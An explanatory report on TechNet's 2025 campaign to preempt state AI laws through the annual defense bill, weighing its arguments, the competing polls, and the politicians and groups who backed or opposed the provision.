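# TechNet's 2025 push to put federal AI preemption in the annual defense bill

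## What was the dispute over state AI laws, and why did it reach the defense bill?

In November 2025 Republican leaders in the US Congress tried to override state laws on artificial intelligence through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy bill. TechNet, a trade association of technology executives, was campaigning for a single federal standard for AI. Congress left the provision out of the final bill. A similar measure had failed in July, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a tax and spending bill. Congress had written almost no rules for AI, while state legislatures had written many, and a company selling one product across the country had to keep up with all of them.

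### TechNet and its members

TechNet's *Our Story* describes the association as a bipartisan network of chief executives and senior executives, with offices in Washington, Silicon Valley and eight other cities. TechNet's *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a letter to the White House science office, gives the membership as over 100 companies with more than five million employees. Linda Moore, the president and chief executive, is a Democrat who was deputy political director in Bill Clinton's White House, according to a Wired profile quoted by Tech Oversight (2024), a group critical of the largest technology companies. Moore works with an executive council of business leaders, which Aparna Bawa, chief operating officer of Zoom, chaired in 2025. That year TechNet listed the top legal executives of Google and Amazon among the council's members. Mamoon Hamid, a partner at the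 venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, became chair in June 2026, according to TechNet.

Several of the best-known AI developers belong to TechNet. Its *Member Announcements* record that OpenAI, Anthropic, Scale AI, Cohere, ElevenLabs and Liquid AI joined. Google, Meta, Amazon, DoorDash, Intuit and Mastercard featured in a presentation that TechNet (2024) gave to a Colorado legislative task force on how its members use AI. This range of companies matters politically because only a few members train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A law on the use of AI in hiring or health care therefore affects many more members than a law aimed at frontier developers.

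Companies want groups like TechNet for support on Capitol Hill and help fighting bills they dislike, according to Axios' *TechNet's new members include chips, AI companies* (2024), which covered Cohere and ElevenLabs joining. TechNet uses ordinary lobbying methods. According to its *Benefits of Membership*, its staff track bills, meet lawmakers, write letters, testify at hearings and host fundraisers, and its political action committees support candidates. Each spring, TechNet brings members' executives to Washington to make their case in person.

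TechNet's state operation is unusually large. By its own count, it worked on 808 state and territorial bills on all subjects in 2025, and its position prevailed 87 percent of the time, though it doesn't explain what counts as prevailing. Pluribus News' *How Big Tech leverages its influence in statehouses* identified at least a dozen technology trade groups active in state capitals, often alongside their member companies' own lobbyists.

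### Preemption, moratorium and federal standard

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. It is based on the supremacy clause of the US Constitution, and Congress can do it expressly by writing a statute that specifies which state laws are overridden.

In this dispute, a moratorium is a fixed-term ban on states enforcing their AI laws. Congress may impose one with or without federal rules to replace the state ones. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report by Alvarez (2025) for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, distinguishes a moratorium from preemption because state laws stay on the books and can be enforced again when the period ends. But a law protects nobody while states can't enforce it, and Alvarez accepts that the 2025 moratorium would have worked much like broad preemption.

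Advocates of national AI rules, or a "federal standard," disagree about what should happen to state rules. A federal standard could replace them, giving companies one set of obligations, or set a minimum that states could exceed. Alvarez favors a minimum and points to the Clean Air Act, under which California adopted stricter vehicle-emission rules than the national baseline and more than a dozen states followed. Supporters of preemption often cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which stopped states from taxing internet access. Alvarez responds that the act covered one well-defined activity, whereas a ban on "regulating" AI would affect employment, housing, elections and many other areas.

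During the budget fight, TechNet's *Get the Facts* defended a pause that would give Congress time to write a national framework. By late November, a few months later, TechNet was defending a federal standard that would preempt state laws outright.

### The state laws at issue

Four measures illustrate what a federal override could have reached. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE bill would similarly require companies with the most advanced models to write safety protocols against worst-case outcomes such as the development of deadly weapons, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). The legislature passed it in June, and in early December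 it still awaited Governor Kathy Hochul's decision. CCIA's *State Artificial Intelligence Landscape 2025* (2025), a survey by another technology trade group, sets out the industry's general complaint that such laws could stifle innovation and burden developers and users with compliance work.

Colorado's AI Act, passed in May 2024, regulates the use of AI more than its development. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025), it requires risk assessments and transparency for "high-risk" systems in areas such as employment, health care and housing. TechNet had lobbied hard on the details. In its 2024 presentation, it sought narrower definitions, called the consumer's right to appeal an AI decision "untenable in its current form" and called a delay prudent. The legislature later moved the starting date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, so the act that industry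 cited most often as a burden had not yet taken effect during the fight over the defense bill.

One child-safety example is Texas's HB 149, which from January 1, 2026 prohibits AI systems intended to encourage self-harm or to hold simulated sexual conversations while imitating a child. *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence*, TechNet's slides for New Mexico legislators, states that TechNet ended up neutral on the bill. The Texas law also shows why the politics did not divide neatly by party, since Texas is a Republican state.

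TechNet's October letter cited over 1,000 AI bills introduced in state legislatures in 2025, but far fewer became law. By August, about 120 had passed, according to Pluribus News figures in LexisNexis' *Tech Industry’s Battle against AI Regulation in CA & More* (2025). Not all of those set rules for AI developers, since TechNet's own slides list deepfakes, task forces and state agencies' use of AI among the bills' subjects.

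### The first attempt: from the House ban to the 99–1 vote

Republicans first tried to block state AI laws through the reconciliation bill, the 2025 tax and spending package that became the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, but a reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority. IAPP's *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules* noted that the package might therefore pass without any Democratic support. However, the Byrd rule keeps out provisions whose effect on the federal budget is merely incidental, and a ban on state AI laws looked vulnerable to that rule. The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025) reported in May that Republicans might defend the ban by linking it to a $500 million plan for AI in federal agencies.

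The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the ban on May 14 by 29 votes to 24, over united Democratic opposition, according to Inside Global Tech. The full House passed the package on May 22 by 215 to 214. The ban would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce, as quoted by PolitiFact. It would have applied even if Congress never wrote its own rules. Shortly before the full House vote, House Republicans added an exemption for state laws with criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explained other exceptions, including one for state laws whose main purpose and effect was to remove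 legal obstacles to AI.

Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, led the measure in the Senate. According to Alvarez, Cruz's first text was close to the House version but dropped the exemption for criminal laws, so it could have blocked a Utah statute that extends the definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images. It mentioned federal broadband grants only in passing. After the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, raised concerns, Cruz tied enforcement more explicitly to the grants, so that states wanting the money would have to refrain from regulating AI.

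It was never settled how much federal money states would lose by regulating AI. Insurance Journal (2025) described a restriction only on a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. The Center for American Progress read the text as probably covering the entire $42.5 billion broadband program to which the fund belonged. A state could turn down a share of $500 million fairly easily, but the threat of losing its share of the larger sum would have made the condition very hard to refuse. Some Republicans objected to the measure for this reason, as Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported. Others thought their own states had worthwhile AI rules to protect. Seventeen Republican governors and a coalition of 40 state attorneys general also publicly opposed the moratorium.

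Cruz then negotiated with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state had passed a law protecting musicians from AI cloning of their voices. They agreed on five years instead of ten, with exemptions for certain kinds of state law. But critics argued in PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that even an exempted law could lose its exemption if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn abandoned the deal and offered an amendment with Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, to strike the whole provision. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 early on July 1.

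Cruz was among the 99 senators who voted for the amendment. He had withdrawn the compromise after it collapsed, and opposing the amendment would have put him on record supporting a measure that was bound to fail. According to The Hill, as quoted in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*, Cruz acknowledged that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". The lone dissenter, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, opposed the wider budget bill anyway. The tally is therefore weak evidence of how many senators would have accepted preemption in another form, and the Senate never held a roll-call vote on the five-year version.

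Blackburn's explanation also suggests that she objected to the timing. She wanted Congress to pass a children's online safety act and a privacy framework first, both preemptive, and said that until then "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens", as MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill* reported. Cantwell, too, said the vote left room to work on a federal framework, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Even Alvarez, who wanted the idea abandoned, concluded that it had failed because of how Cruz shaped it to fit the reconciliation rules, not because nearly every senator rejected a ban on state AI laws. But Republicans controlled the Senate and could not hold a majority for this text, and Republican governors still objected.

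### Why the defense bill

The NDAA offered a second chance before the end of the year. Congress has passed one every year since 1961, and few members want to be seen voting against the armed forces. This attracts riders, which are provisions on other subjects that could struggle to pass alone. Adam Kovacevich, head of the technology lobbying group Chamber of Progress, called the bill "the last train leaving the station in 2025" in Bloomberg Government's *Year-End Defense Bill Lures Lobbyists Looking to Hitch a Ride* (2025).

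The way Congress finishes the bill also helps riders pass. The House and the Senate each pass a version, and then a few leaders, chiefly the senior Republicans and Democrats on the two Armed Services committees, negotiate a common text in private. Both chambers vote on that text as a package. A rider added during the negotiations can reach the floor without a hearing or a committee vote, and a senator who dislikes it has to decide whether it is worth opposing the whole defense bill.

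The Byrd rule does not apply to the NDAA, so the drafters no longer needed to present a ban on state laws as a condition on broadband money. However, they needed 60 votes in the Senate. With 53 Republican seats, that meant at least seven non-Republican votes, even if every Republican voted in favor. Lima-Strong (2025) judged in *Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium on AI Laws* that the leaders would probably have to write something narrower than the versions that had failed.

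House Majority Leader Steve Scalise confirmed in mid-November that the House was considering adding AI preemption to the defense bill. By then, both chambers had already passed their versions without it, according to *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, which MacKenzie wrote for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposed the measure. Nobody had published a text of the proposal. Leaders hoped to settle the defense package before Thanksgiving, on November 27, which left them about ten days to put preemption into their agreement. If that failed, supporters could try a floor amendment in December.

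## What did TechNet ask for, and how good was its case?

TechNet wanted Congress to stop states from regulating frontier models and from ordering companies to audit their AI systems or assess their impact. States would keep their laws on child safety, privacy, consumer protection and discrimination. In its main public statements of autumn 2025, TechNet presented this as a national AI policy and did not mention the defense bill.

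### From "full federal preemption" to a narrower request

In a letter of October 31, 2024, TechNet (2024) told the four party leaders in Congress that a national AI strategy "must include full federal preemption". Carl Holshouser, its executive vice president, noted that the number of state AI bills had grown from 69 in 2023 to 473 by the date of the letter. He did not name any type of state law that should survive. TechNet proposed a modest federal role by comparison, asking Congress to permanently authorize the federal government's AI Safety Institute and have it focus on the science of assessing models.

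In a June 2025 op-ed, Moore defended the moratorium as a pause while Congress wrote national rules. Moore wrote that those rules should leave states room to deal with high-risk consumer uses of AI where existing law had clear gaps. But the moratorium Moore was asking Congress to pass lacked that concession, since the House text covered almost any state law regulating AI.

Liz O'Bagy, one of TechNet's federal lobbyists, described the request most precisely in an essay that autumn. O'Bagy wanted a national framework that would preempt state regulation of "frontier AI labs and models" and stop states from imposing "mandates like algorithmic audits or impact assessments". An algorithmic audit checks how a system behaves, for instance whether it rejects qualified job applicants from one group more often than from another. An impact assessment is a company's written study of the harm its system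 could do. O'Bagy argued that if any such requirements were needed, the federal government should set them under existing civil rights standards.

In its October 27 comment to the White House science office, TechNet asked for a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models, to last until federal rules existed. It also wanted federal law to override any state rule that reduced access to publicly available data, which developers use to train their models. In the November version of its "Get the Facts" page, TechNet wrote more cautiously of "carefully crafted preemption provisions" and listed the laws that states would keep.

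TechNet's request had narrowed since 2024, but its position still varied on whether a federal framework would come with preemption or after it. O'Bagy described the two arriving together, while the October proposal would require states to stop regulating first. If Congress then failed to agree on a framework, frontier developers would have no state or federal rules written for them until it did.

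### What TechNet did about the defense bill

TechNet lobbied both chambers on the NDAA, according to its *Lobbying Report* (2025) of October 20, which names O'Bagy and a colleague, Michael Ward, as the lobbyists. Its previous *Lobbying Report* (2025), filed with the U.S. Senate in July, did not list the bill.

Neither filing shows that TechNet asked for the rider. Lobbyists must disclose the subjects they work on, but not their position. TechNet listed AI and the NDAA under different headings and didn't mention preemption under either. A technology association also has other reasons to follow a bill that affects what the military buys. Judging by its date, the October report covers July to September, a period that ended about seven weeks before Scalise confirmed that House leaders were considering the idea.

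The timing of TechNet's "Get the Facts" page more strongly suggests that it supported the rider. The page cites a poll that ended on November 24, so it appeared while leaders were negotiating the defense bill. It responded to what TechNet called "myths" about a federal standard that policymakers in Washington were then considering. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) described a coalition of technology companies pressing lawmakers to use the defense bill to preempt state AI laws. We can reasonably infer that TechNet favored the rider and timed its material to help, but its own documents establish only that it campaigned for preemption and lobbied on the NDAA.

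### Which state laws would have survived

California's SB 53 applies to the largest developers of frontier models, so both O'Bagy's framework and a moratorium of the kind TechNet proposed in October would have overridden it. It is less clear what would have replaced it. TechNet asked the administration to develop federal regulations and harmonize standards for testing AI, but in the same comment it wrote that AI-specific rules should fill only proven gaps in existing law. It favored the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and wanted regulators to presume that companies following it had met key legal obligations. In its passage on preemption, TechNet named no federal duty comparable to SB 53's requirement to report serious safety incidents.

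TechNet promised that states would lose nothing on child safety. Texas's HB 149 shows why that promise depended on how Congress drafted the preemption clause. The law protects children, among others, by prohibiting certain AI systems, including those intended to encourage self-harm. A clause preempting all state laws that regulate AI systems would therefore override it unless Congress wrote an exemption. TechNet's assurance applied only to "well-structured" measures, and it cited as evidence the June reconciliation text and a September framework from the Senate Commerce Committee, neither of which was the text under negotiation. Adams (2025) reported in *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA* on December 2 that the precise language was still unknown and could make many state child-protection laws moot.

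TechNet also noted that the September framework mentioned expanding the Take It Down Act, a federal law against exploitative deepfake images. The expansion would help children whose faces appear in such images but would do little about a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

Colorado's act aims to prevent discrimination, which TechNet said states could continue to fight, but it relies on risk assessments, which O'Bagy wanted to stop states from requiring. Together, these two positions would let Colorado punish discrimination after it happened but not make companies look for it beforehand. But a rejected job applicant rarely knows how software ranked the candidates, and may have no grounds for a complaint without some record of how the system works. In TechNet's view, civil rights law already applies to decisions made with AI, and additional paperwork burdens lawful uses along with unlawful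 ones.

The exception for high-risk consumer uses might not protect the Colorado act from preemption either. In October TechNet limited that exception to cases where "no existing regulation is applicable". Discrimination law already applies to hiring and housing, so a company could argue that the exception does not cover Colorado's act.

TechNet gave artists and writers a similar assurance, warning on its November page that conflicting state laws on copyright and training data could weaken creators' rights. But in the October comment, it had asked federal agencies to reaffirm that fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying, covers AI training. Creators who want payment for training data would have little reason to see that position as protection.

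### Compliance costs for startups

TechNet's most frequent argument was that a patchwork of state laws hurts small companies most. A large company can pay lawyers to follow every state's rules, while a startup has to take the money from product development. In October TechNet argued more specifically that states define terms such as "high-risk AI" differently, so a company with one national product needs several compliance programs. That cost is plausible, although TechNet did not name two state laws that a company could not satisfy at the same time.

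O'Bagy quoted three Democratic governors, Jared Polis of Colorado, Ned Lamont of Connecticut and Kathy Hochul of New York, who had all criticized state-by-state regulation. Colorado's legislature had just delayed the state's AI act over costs and compliance. The governors' statements are good evidence that the concern extended beyond industry, but governors can want Congress to act without wanting it to override their states' laws.

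TechNet relied on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for its figures. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the Chamber, began with a Common Sense Institute study, which projected that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output by 2030 because of its act. They then used an economic model to estimate the effects of applying Colorado's requirements nationwide. Slower AI investment by small businesses could eliminate 92,000 jobs. If productivity also fell by 1 percent nationally, as the Institute projected for Colorado, the losses could reach 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion of GDP.

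This calculation measures the cost of strict rules, but TechNet was complaining about rules that differ between states. Crenshaw and Richards modeled every state imposing the same requirements as Colorado, so their model would show the same losses if Congress made those requirements the national standard. Their results are an argument against Colorado's approach at any level of government, and they don't measure the extra cost of having 50 different versions. Colorado's act had also not taken effect, so the study they started from was a projection too.

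The Chamber's survey is more relevant. It found that 65 percent of small businesses worried about rising litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local laws. A third said they would scale down their use of AI if they had to comply with rules like those in Colorado and California. Most had not yet had to comply with such rules, so their answers are evidence of what owners feared and expected to do. In June, TechNet had supported its small-business argument with even less evidence. It identified its source only as "cs.CY/Cornell University, January 2023", which is a subject category on a preprint server and a date more than a year before Colorado passed its act.

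The startup argument is also much stronger against some of the laws TechNet targeted than others. Colorado's act could affect a small company that sells hiring software. SB 53 applies to the largest frontier developers, who can afford lawyers, so the cost to startups is a weak reason for overriding it. TechNet needed its arguments about China and expertise to make a case against frontier laws.

S&P Global (2025) quoted another argument for preemption, that overriding state rules would cut the government's procurement costs and later raise federal revenues. This argument would have connected preemption to a defense bill more directly than TechNet's concern for startups did.

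### Competition with China

TechNet argued that conflicting state rules would slow American developers while China moved ahead. O'Bagy said the United States came to lead the internet industry after Congress regulated it lightly in its early years, while Europe regulated heavily and fell behind. O'Bagy accused many states of copying the European model.

Europe is an awkward example for a campaign against fragmentation, because the EU AI Act, which TechNet criticized in October for its "rigid classification system", sets common rules for the whole European Union. If regulation held European companies back, strictness is at least as likely a cause as inconsistency. The comparison supports light rules, whether federal or state.

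The California Attorney General (2025) made the opposite case to congressional leaders on November 21. California passed the country's first comprehensive privacy law, and it is home to 32 of the world's 50 top AI companies. This counts against the idea that state regulation necessarily drives technology companies away. It is weaker evidence about frontier AI rules, because many of those companies chose California long before Newsom signed SB 53 that September, and it was too early to see how the law affected the pace of AI development.

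Both sides therefore argued largely from analogy. Time and money spent on compliance could delay new models, and a delay could matter in a close race. But TechNet gave no estimate of the delay from state laws on its November page. Its poll found that 69 percent of voters worried about other countries moving faster on AI, which shows that the subject matters to voters but not that state laws are slowing American companies.

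### Whether states have the expertise

O'Bagy argued that state officials lack the technical knowledge and "national security context" to set safety standards for frontier models, and that NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation should set them instead. This is TechNet's strongest argument where frontier models are concerned. Judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon may require specialist testers and classified information, and it makes little sense for 50 states to build that capacity separately.

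However, California needs less expertise to enforce SB 53 than the argument assumes. The law sets no technical limits for frontier models, and the state can enforce the law's publishing and reporting duties without running its own tests for weapons risks. TechNet also undermined the contrast between state and federal officials when it told the White House in an October comment that many federal agencies "lack sufficient in-house AI expertise" and proposed a program to recruit and train specialists. The federal government could build that expertise, but if Congress chose a moratorium, the states would have to give up their rules before it had done so.

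NASCIO (2025), the association of state chief information officers, objected on this ground in a November 26 letter to Congress. It wanted state and federal governments to share the work and warned that preemption before a federal framework existed would endanger public safety, privacy and equity. Its members know the subject because they run state technology systems, but they also have an interest in keeping state authority.

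TechNet also cited public opinion on expertise. In its *National Tracking Poll* (2025), 68 percent of voters agreed with a single statement that state and local authorities may be unable to identify security vulnerabilities and should not set "national security standards" for AI. TechNet's summary shortened the quoted phrase to "security standards", but the word "national" matters. National security is already a federal responsibility, so a voter could agree with the statement and still want California to collect safety reports.

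### What voters wanted

TechNet (2025) announced that 75 percent of voters wanted a single national AI policy, including 76 percent of Republicans and 72 percent of Democrats. Morning Consult had surveyed 1,978 registered voters online from November 22 to 24, with a margin of error of two percentage points. The 75 percent figure came from the second of two attempts at the same question.

Morning Consult asked voters twice to choose between a single national policy on AI development and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies". The first time, voters favored the national policy by 71 percent to 29, after a question about China winning the AI race and a statement in favor of a national standard. Morning Consult then presented a series of statements, mostly about the dangers of fragmented state laws for startups, national security and competition with China. Only one question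 included an argument for state action, which was that federal regulation is too slow. When voters chose again, the result was 75 to 25.

The later statements moved the result by only four points, so they do not explain most of the majority. The answer options probably mattered more. Voters could not answer "don't know," which 14 to 22 percent chose on the related questions that offered it. They also could not choose national rules supplemented by state rules.

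Other pollsters found majorities against preemption. For the Institute for Family Studies' *Poll*, released on November 21, the institute and YouGov asked voters about Congress using "a military spending bill" to stop states from making rules for AI. Opponents outnumbered supporters three to one, and even Trump voters opposed it, 43 percent to 25. The institute, a research group concerned with marriage and family life, opposed preemption.

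*National AI Toplines* (2025), from the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, reports a survey of 2,257 likely voters on November 24 and 25, almost the same days as TechNet's. Demand Progress asked about state laws in general and about the choice that TechNet had left out.

| Poll | What voters considered | For one policy or blocking states | For state laws or against blocking | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
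| TechNet, first time | One national policy or 50 state policies | 71% | 29% | Not offered |
| TechNet, second time | The same choice, after the statements | 75% | 25% | Not offered |
| Institute for Family Studies | Blocking state AI regulation through a military spending bill | 19% | 57% | 24% |
| Demand Progress | Whether states should be allowed to make their own AI laws | 35% | 52% | 12% |
| Demand Progress | A single standard with no further state rules, or a federal minimum that states may exceed | 34% | 53% | 13% |

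The institute's poll question combined preemption with an unusual way of passing it, so some voters may have objected to the use of a military bill rather than to preemption itself. That is unlikely to explain the whole result, because *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3 to 1 Margin* (Toscano and Bailey, 2025) found similar opposition among 763 voters in June, before the defense bill was involved. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) also reported opposition in both parties to the ten-year version.

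Like TechNet, Demand Progress primed its respondents, but in the opposite direction. Before asking about state laws, it asked whether they trusted technology companies to prioritize safety and whether those companies had too much influence over AI policy. By the time it offered the federal minimum, the number of respondents had fallen to 1,529.

The results are compatible because the pollsters compared different things. Someone may prefer one national policy to 50 unrelated ones and still object when Congress proposes to block state laws without saying what would replace them. TechNet asked about that preference, and the institute asked about that objection. Demand Progress's poll came closest to the actual dispute, which was whether a federal standard should also limit the states, and TechNet's position lost by 19 points in that poll. TechNet's own respondents liked the idea of states keeping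 some role, with 70 percent agreeing that national standards would be crucial and "can still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents".

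## Who backed the provision, and who opposed it?

The White House and House Republican leaders pushed to put preemption in the defense bill, and several of the largest AI companies had already asked for federal law to override state AI laws. Most congressional Democrats opposed the provision, as did some prominent Republicans, 36 attorneys general, hundreds of state legislators, and a large coalition of unions and advocacy groups. Some opponents were willing to accept preemption, but only if Congress passed federal rules to replace the state laws.

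### Supporters in government

Scalise made the plan public on November 17, when Punchbowl News, which covers Congress, asked him about technology policy in the NDAA. "We're still looking at trying to do that," he said, according to the article reproduced in The Tech Oversight Project's *Zombie AI Preemption Resurrects Despite Near-Universal Opposition* (2025). Until then, House Republican leaders had kept quiet about a second attempt. Punchbowl's reporters expected the attempt to be very difficult because Scalise would need votes from some of the members who had worked to remove the first moratorium.

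President Trump endorsed the idea on Truth Social the next evening, telling Congress to "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill", Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). Trump had made no direct public statement about the moratorium during the summer, and only Cruz had spoken of presidential support, according to Duball in *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. Trump now asked for "one Federal Standard" but named no rule it should contain. He wrote mostly about what he wanted to stop, including state overregulation and what he called "Woke AI", and warned that China would otherwise catch up.

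David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, privately lobbied Congress. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) named Sacks and Scalise as the leaders of the drive, citing people familiar with the discussions. Administration officials had pressed members of Congress for several weeks before Trump posted, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Urges Congress to Block State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). Adams, citing Axios, noted that Cruz and Scalise had shown possible language to colleagues. Trump and Scalise publicly supported the provision, but the accounts of Sacks's role rest on unnamed sources.

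*Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* (Everett, 2025) reports that House leaders were acting at Trump's request and that the fight continued through the Thanksgiving recess. Senate Majority Leader John Thune sounded less committed and did not argue for either side. According to Insurance Journal, he said on December 2 that the White House was looking for something "that works but preserves states' rights" and that both sides were "kind of dug in".

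### Support from industry

Bloomberg Government reported on November 20 that technology lobbyists were "aggressively pushing" lawmakers to use the defense bill. It is harder to tell which companies they represented. There is good evidence that Meta, OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted preemption, but only indirect evidence that they asked for it in the defense bill. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* reports that all four had asked for federal law to override state AI laws in their submissions to Trump's AI Action Plan, months before the defense bill came up. OpenAI also wanted a national framework. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* reports that the summer's moratorium was a top priority for large technology companies such as Meta and venture capital firms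 such as Andreessen Horowitz. When the defense bill attempt failed, Insurance Journal called it a letdown for all four companies, but said only that they had argued for a federal standard that would preempt state rules.

Some AI companies had also welcomed SB 53, the California law that preemption would have overridden. Representative Matsui, a California Democrat, collected their reactions in a letter to congressional leaders (Matsui, 2025). Meta called the law "a positive step", and OpenAI was pleased that it created a path toward harmonization with the federal government. Companies have reasons to be polite about a law that a governor has just signed, so these comments are weak evidence of their views. Anthropic went further and endorsed SB 53, which put it at odds with TechNet, an association it had joined.

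The evidence on the trade associations is also uneven. S&P Global listed the U.S. Chamber of Commerce with Trump and Cruz as supporters of a moratorium on state and local AI rules, which Congress might enact through the NDAA. That nearly names the Chamber as a backer of the rider, although the article did not quote it asking for one. CCIA made a fiscal argument for preemption, estimating that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035. Part of that sum was extra tax revenue from a productivity boom, so the estimate assumes that AI would raise growth and that state laws would hold it back.

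Build American AI, a nonprofit led by executive director Nathan Leamer, ran the most visible public campaign. On November 24 it began spending $10 million on advertising and planned 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices that week, according to CNBC's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025). Congressional leaders hoped to settle the defense package in those last days before Thanksgiving. On the day of Trump's post, Leamer had shared a picture from a White House visit and written that he went there to argue for national AI rules. His public statements asked for a uniform national policy and did not mention the NDAA, though the campaign's timing would have helped the rider.

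Build American AI is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). The super PAC started in August with $100 million and backing from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, according to Fortune (2025). Build American AI does not have to disclose its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025), so its known connection to Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz is through the super PAC.

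### The unpublished drafts

Republican leaders never published a text of the provision, so outsiders could not check which state laws it would override, for how long, or whether any federal rules would replace them. Reporters described several drafts that differed a good deal.

On November 20, the proposals circulating in Washington ranged from language mirroring California's new AI law, SB 53, to a limited form of preemption, and all were still changing, according to Axios' *Republicans ready new proposal to block state AI laws* (2025). A federal version of SB 53 would presumably have made its publishing and reporting duties federal. Other proposals would have exempted AI companies from state AI regulation if they agreed to federal standards in areas such as child safety, Insurance Journal reported the same day. Congressional leaders were also considering merging preemption with rules on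 children's online safety, according to a Politico report cited in Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws*.

As late as December 3, Insurance Journal wrote that some of the proposals would have replaced state efforts with "a narrow set of federal standards". But Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) described the failed proposal as overriding most state AI laws with no additional federal framework. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* likewise criticized Scalise and Cruz for pushing preemption without a meaningful federal standard. These accounts could all be accurate if they describe different drafts, or if some writers thought the proposed federal rules were too limited to count. They don't establish which version the leaders would have chosen.

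Press reports of a ten-year ban are less reliable. Belanger (2025), in *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, wrote that the measure would have blocked state AI laws "for a decade". Ten years was the length of the House moratorium in the reconciliation bill. The text of the new provision was not available, so nobody outside the negotiations could confirm that it also lasted ten years or had any time limit. Markey and Warren (2025), Democratic senators from Massachusetts, wrote more loosely of a "multi-year holiday from state oversight".

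### State officials against the provision

Attorneys general from 36 jurisdictions wrote to congressional leaders on November 25. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* lists signers from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Many represented Republican states, including Louisiana, the home of both Scalise and House Speaker Mike Johnson. Colorado, whose AI Act the industry had criticized heavily, was not on the list. Forty attorneys general had signed the corresponding letter in May, according to Kelley Drye's *State AGs Push Back (Again) Against Proposed State Law AI Ban* (2025).

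Reports disagree about how many state legislators signed a separate November 24 letter against preemption. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation announced over 290 in MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*, but the party breakdown in the same announcement adds up to 280 (176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent). JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* reported over 270, and Werner (2025), in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Reject Nationwide Preemption of AI Laws*, reported more than 300. Later signatures might explain the higher figures. The count of 280 is the best documented, and by that count more than a third of the signatories were Republicans.

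Republican governors were less prominent than in the summer, when 17 had opposed the moratorium. Duball named two who opposed the new attempt, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. Sanders's position then became less clear. In early December her office told The Daily Signal, where Adams works, that she supported Trump's leadership on AI and wanted to help "win the race against China and also protect Americans", but it did not repeat her objection to overriding state laws.

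### Opponents in Congress

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri was the most outspoken Republican opponent. When Scalise gave up on adding the provision to the defense bill, Hawley wrote, "This is a terrible provision and should remain OUT", according to a news article reposted by the blog Spiegelstuff (2025). Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia also objected, as Belanger noted.

Other Republican skeptics disagreed about what should happen instead. A spokesperson for Blackburn told Fox News that the senator would keep working to pass federal standards and rein in technology companies that preyed on children. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, who had also helped block the summer's moratorium, doubted that Congress would produce a good framework and told the same outlet that "we'd be far better off if we passed a lot fewer laws". Adding stricter federal rules might have won over Blackburn but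 given Johnson another reason to object.

Democrats had more direct power over the outcome because the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate. On November 17, Brian Schatz of Hawaii called the provision "a poison pill" and promised that "we will block it", Lima-Strong reported. Three days later, Markey and Warren asked Senate Democrats to oppose any version of the NDAA that contained the moratorium, which meant voting against the whole defense bill over a single provision.

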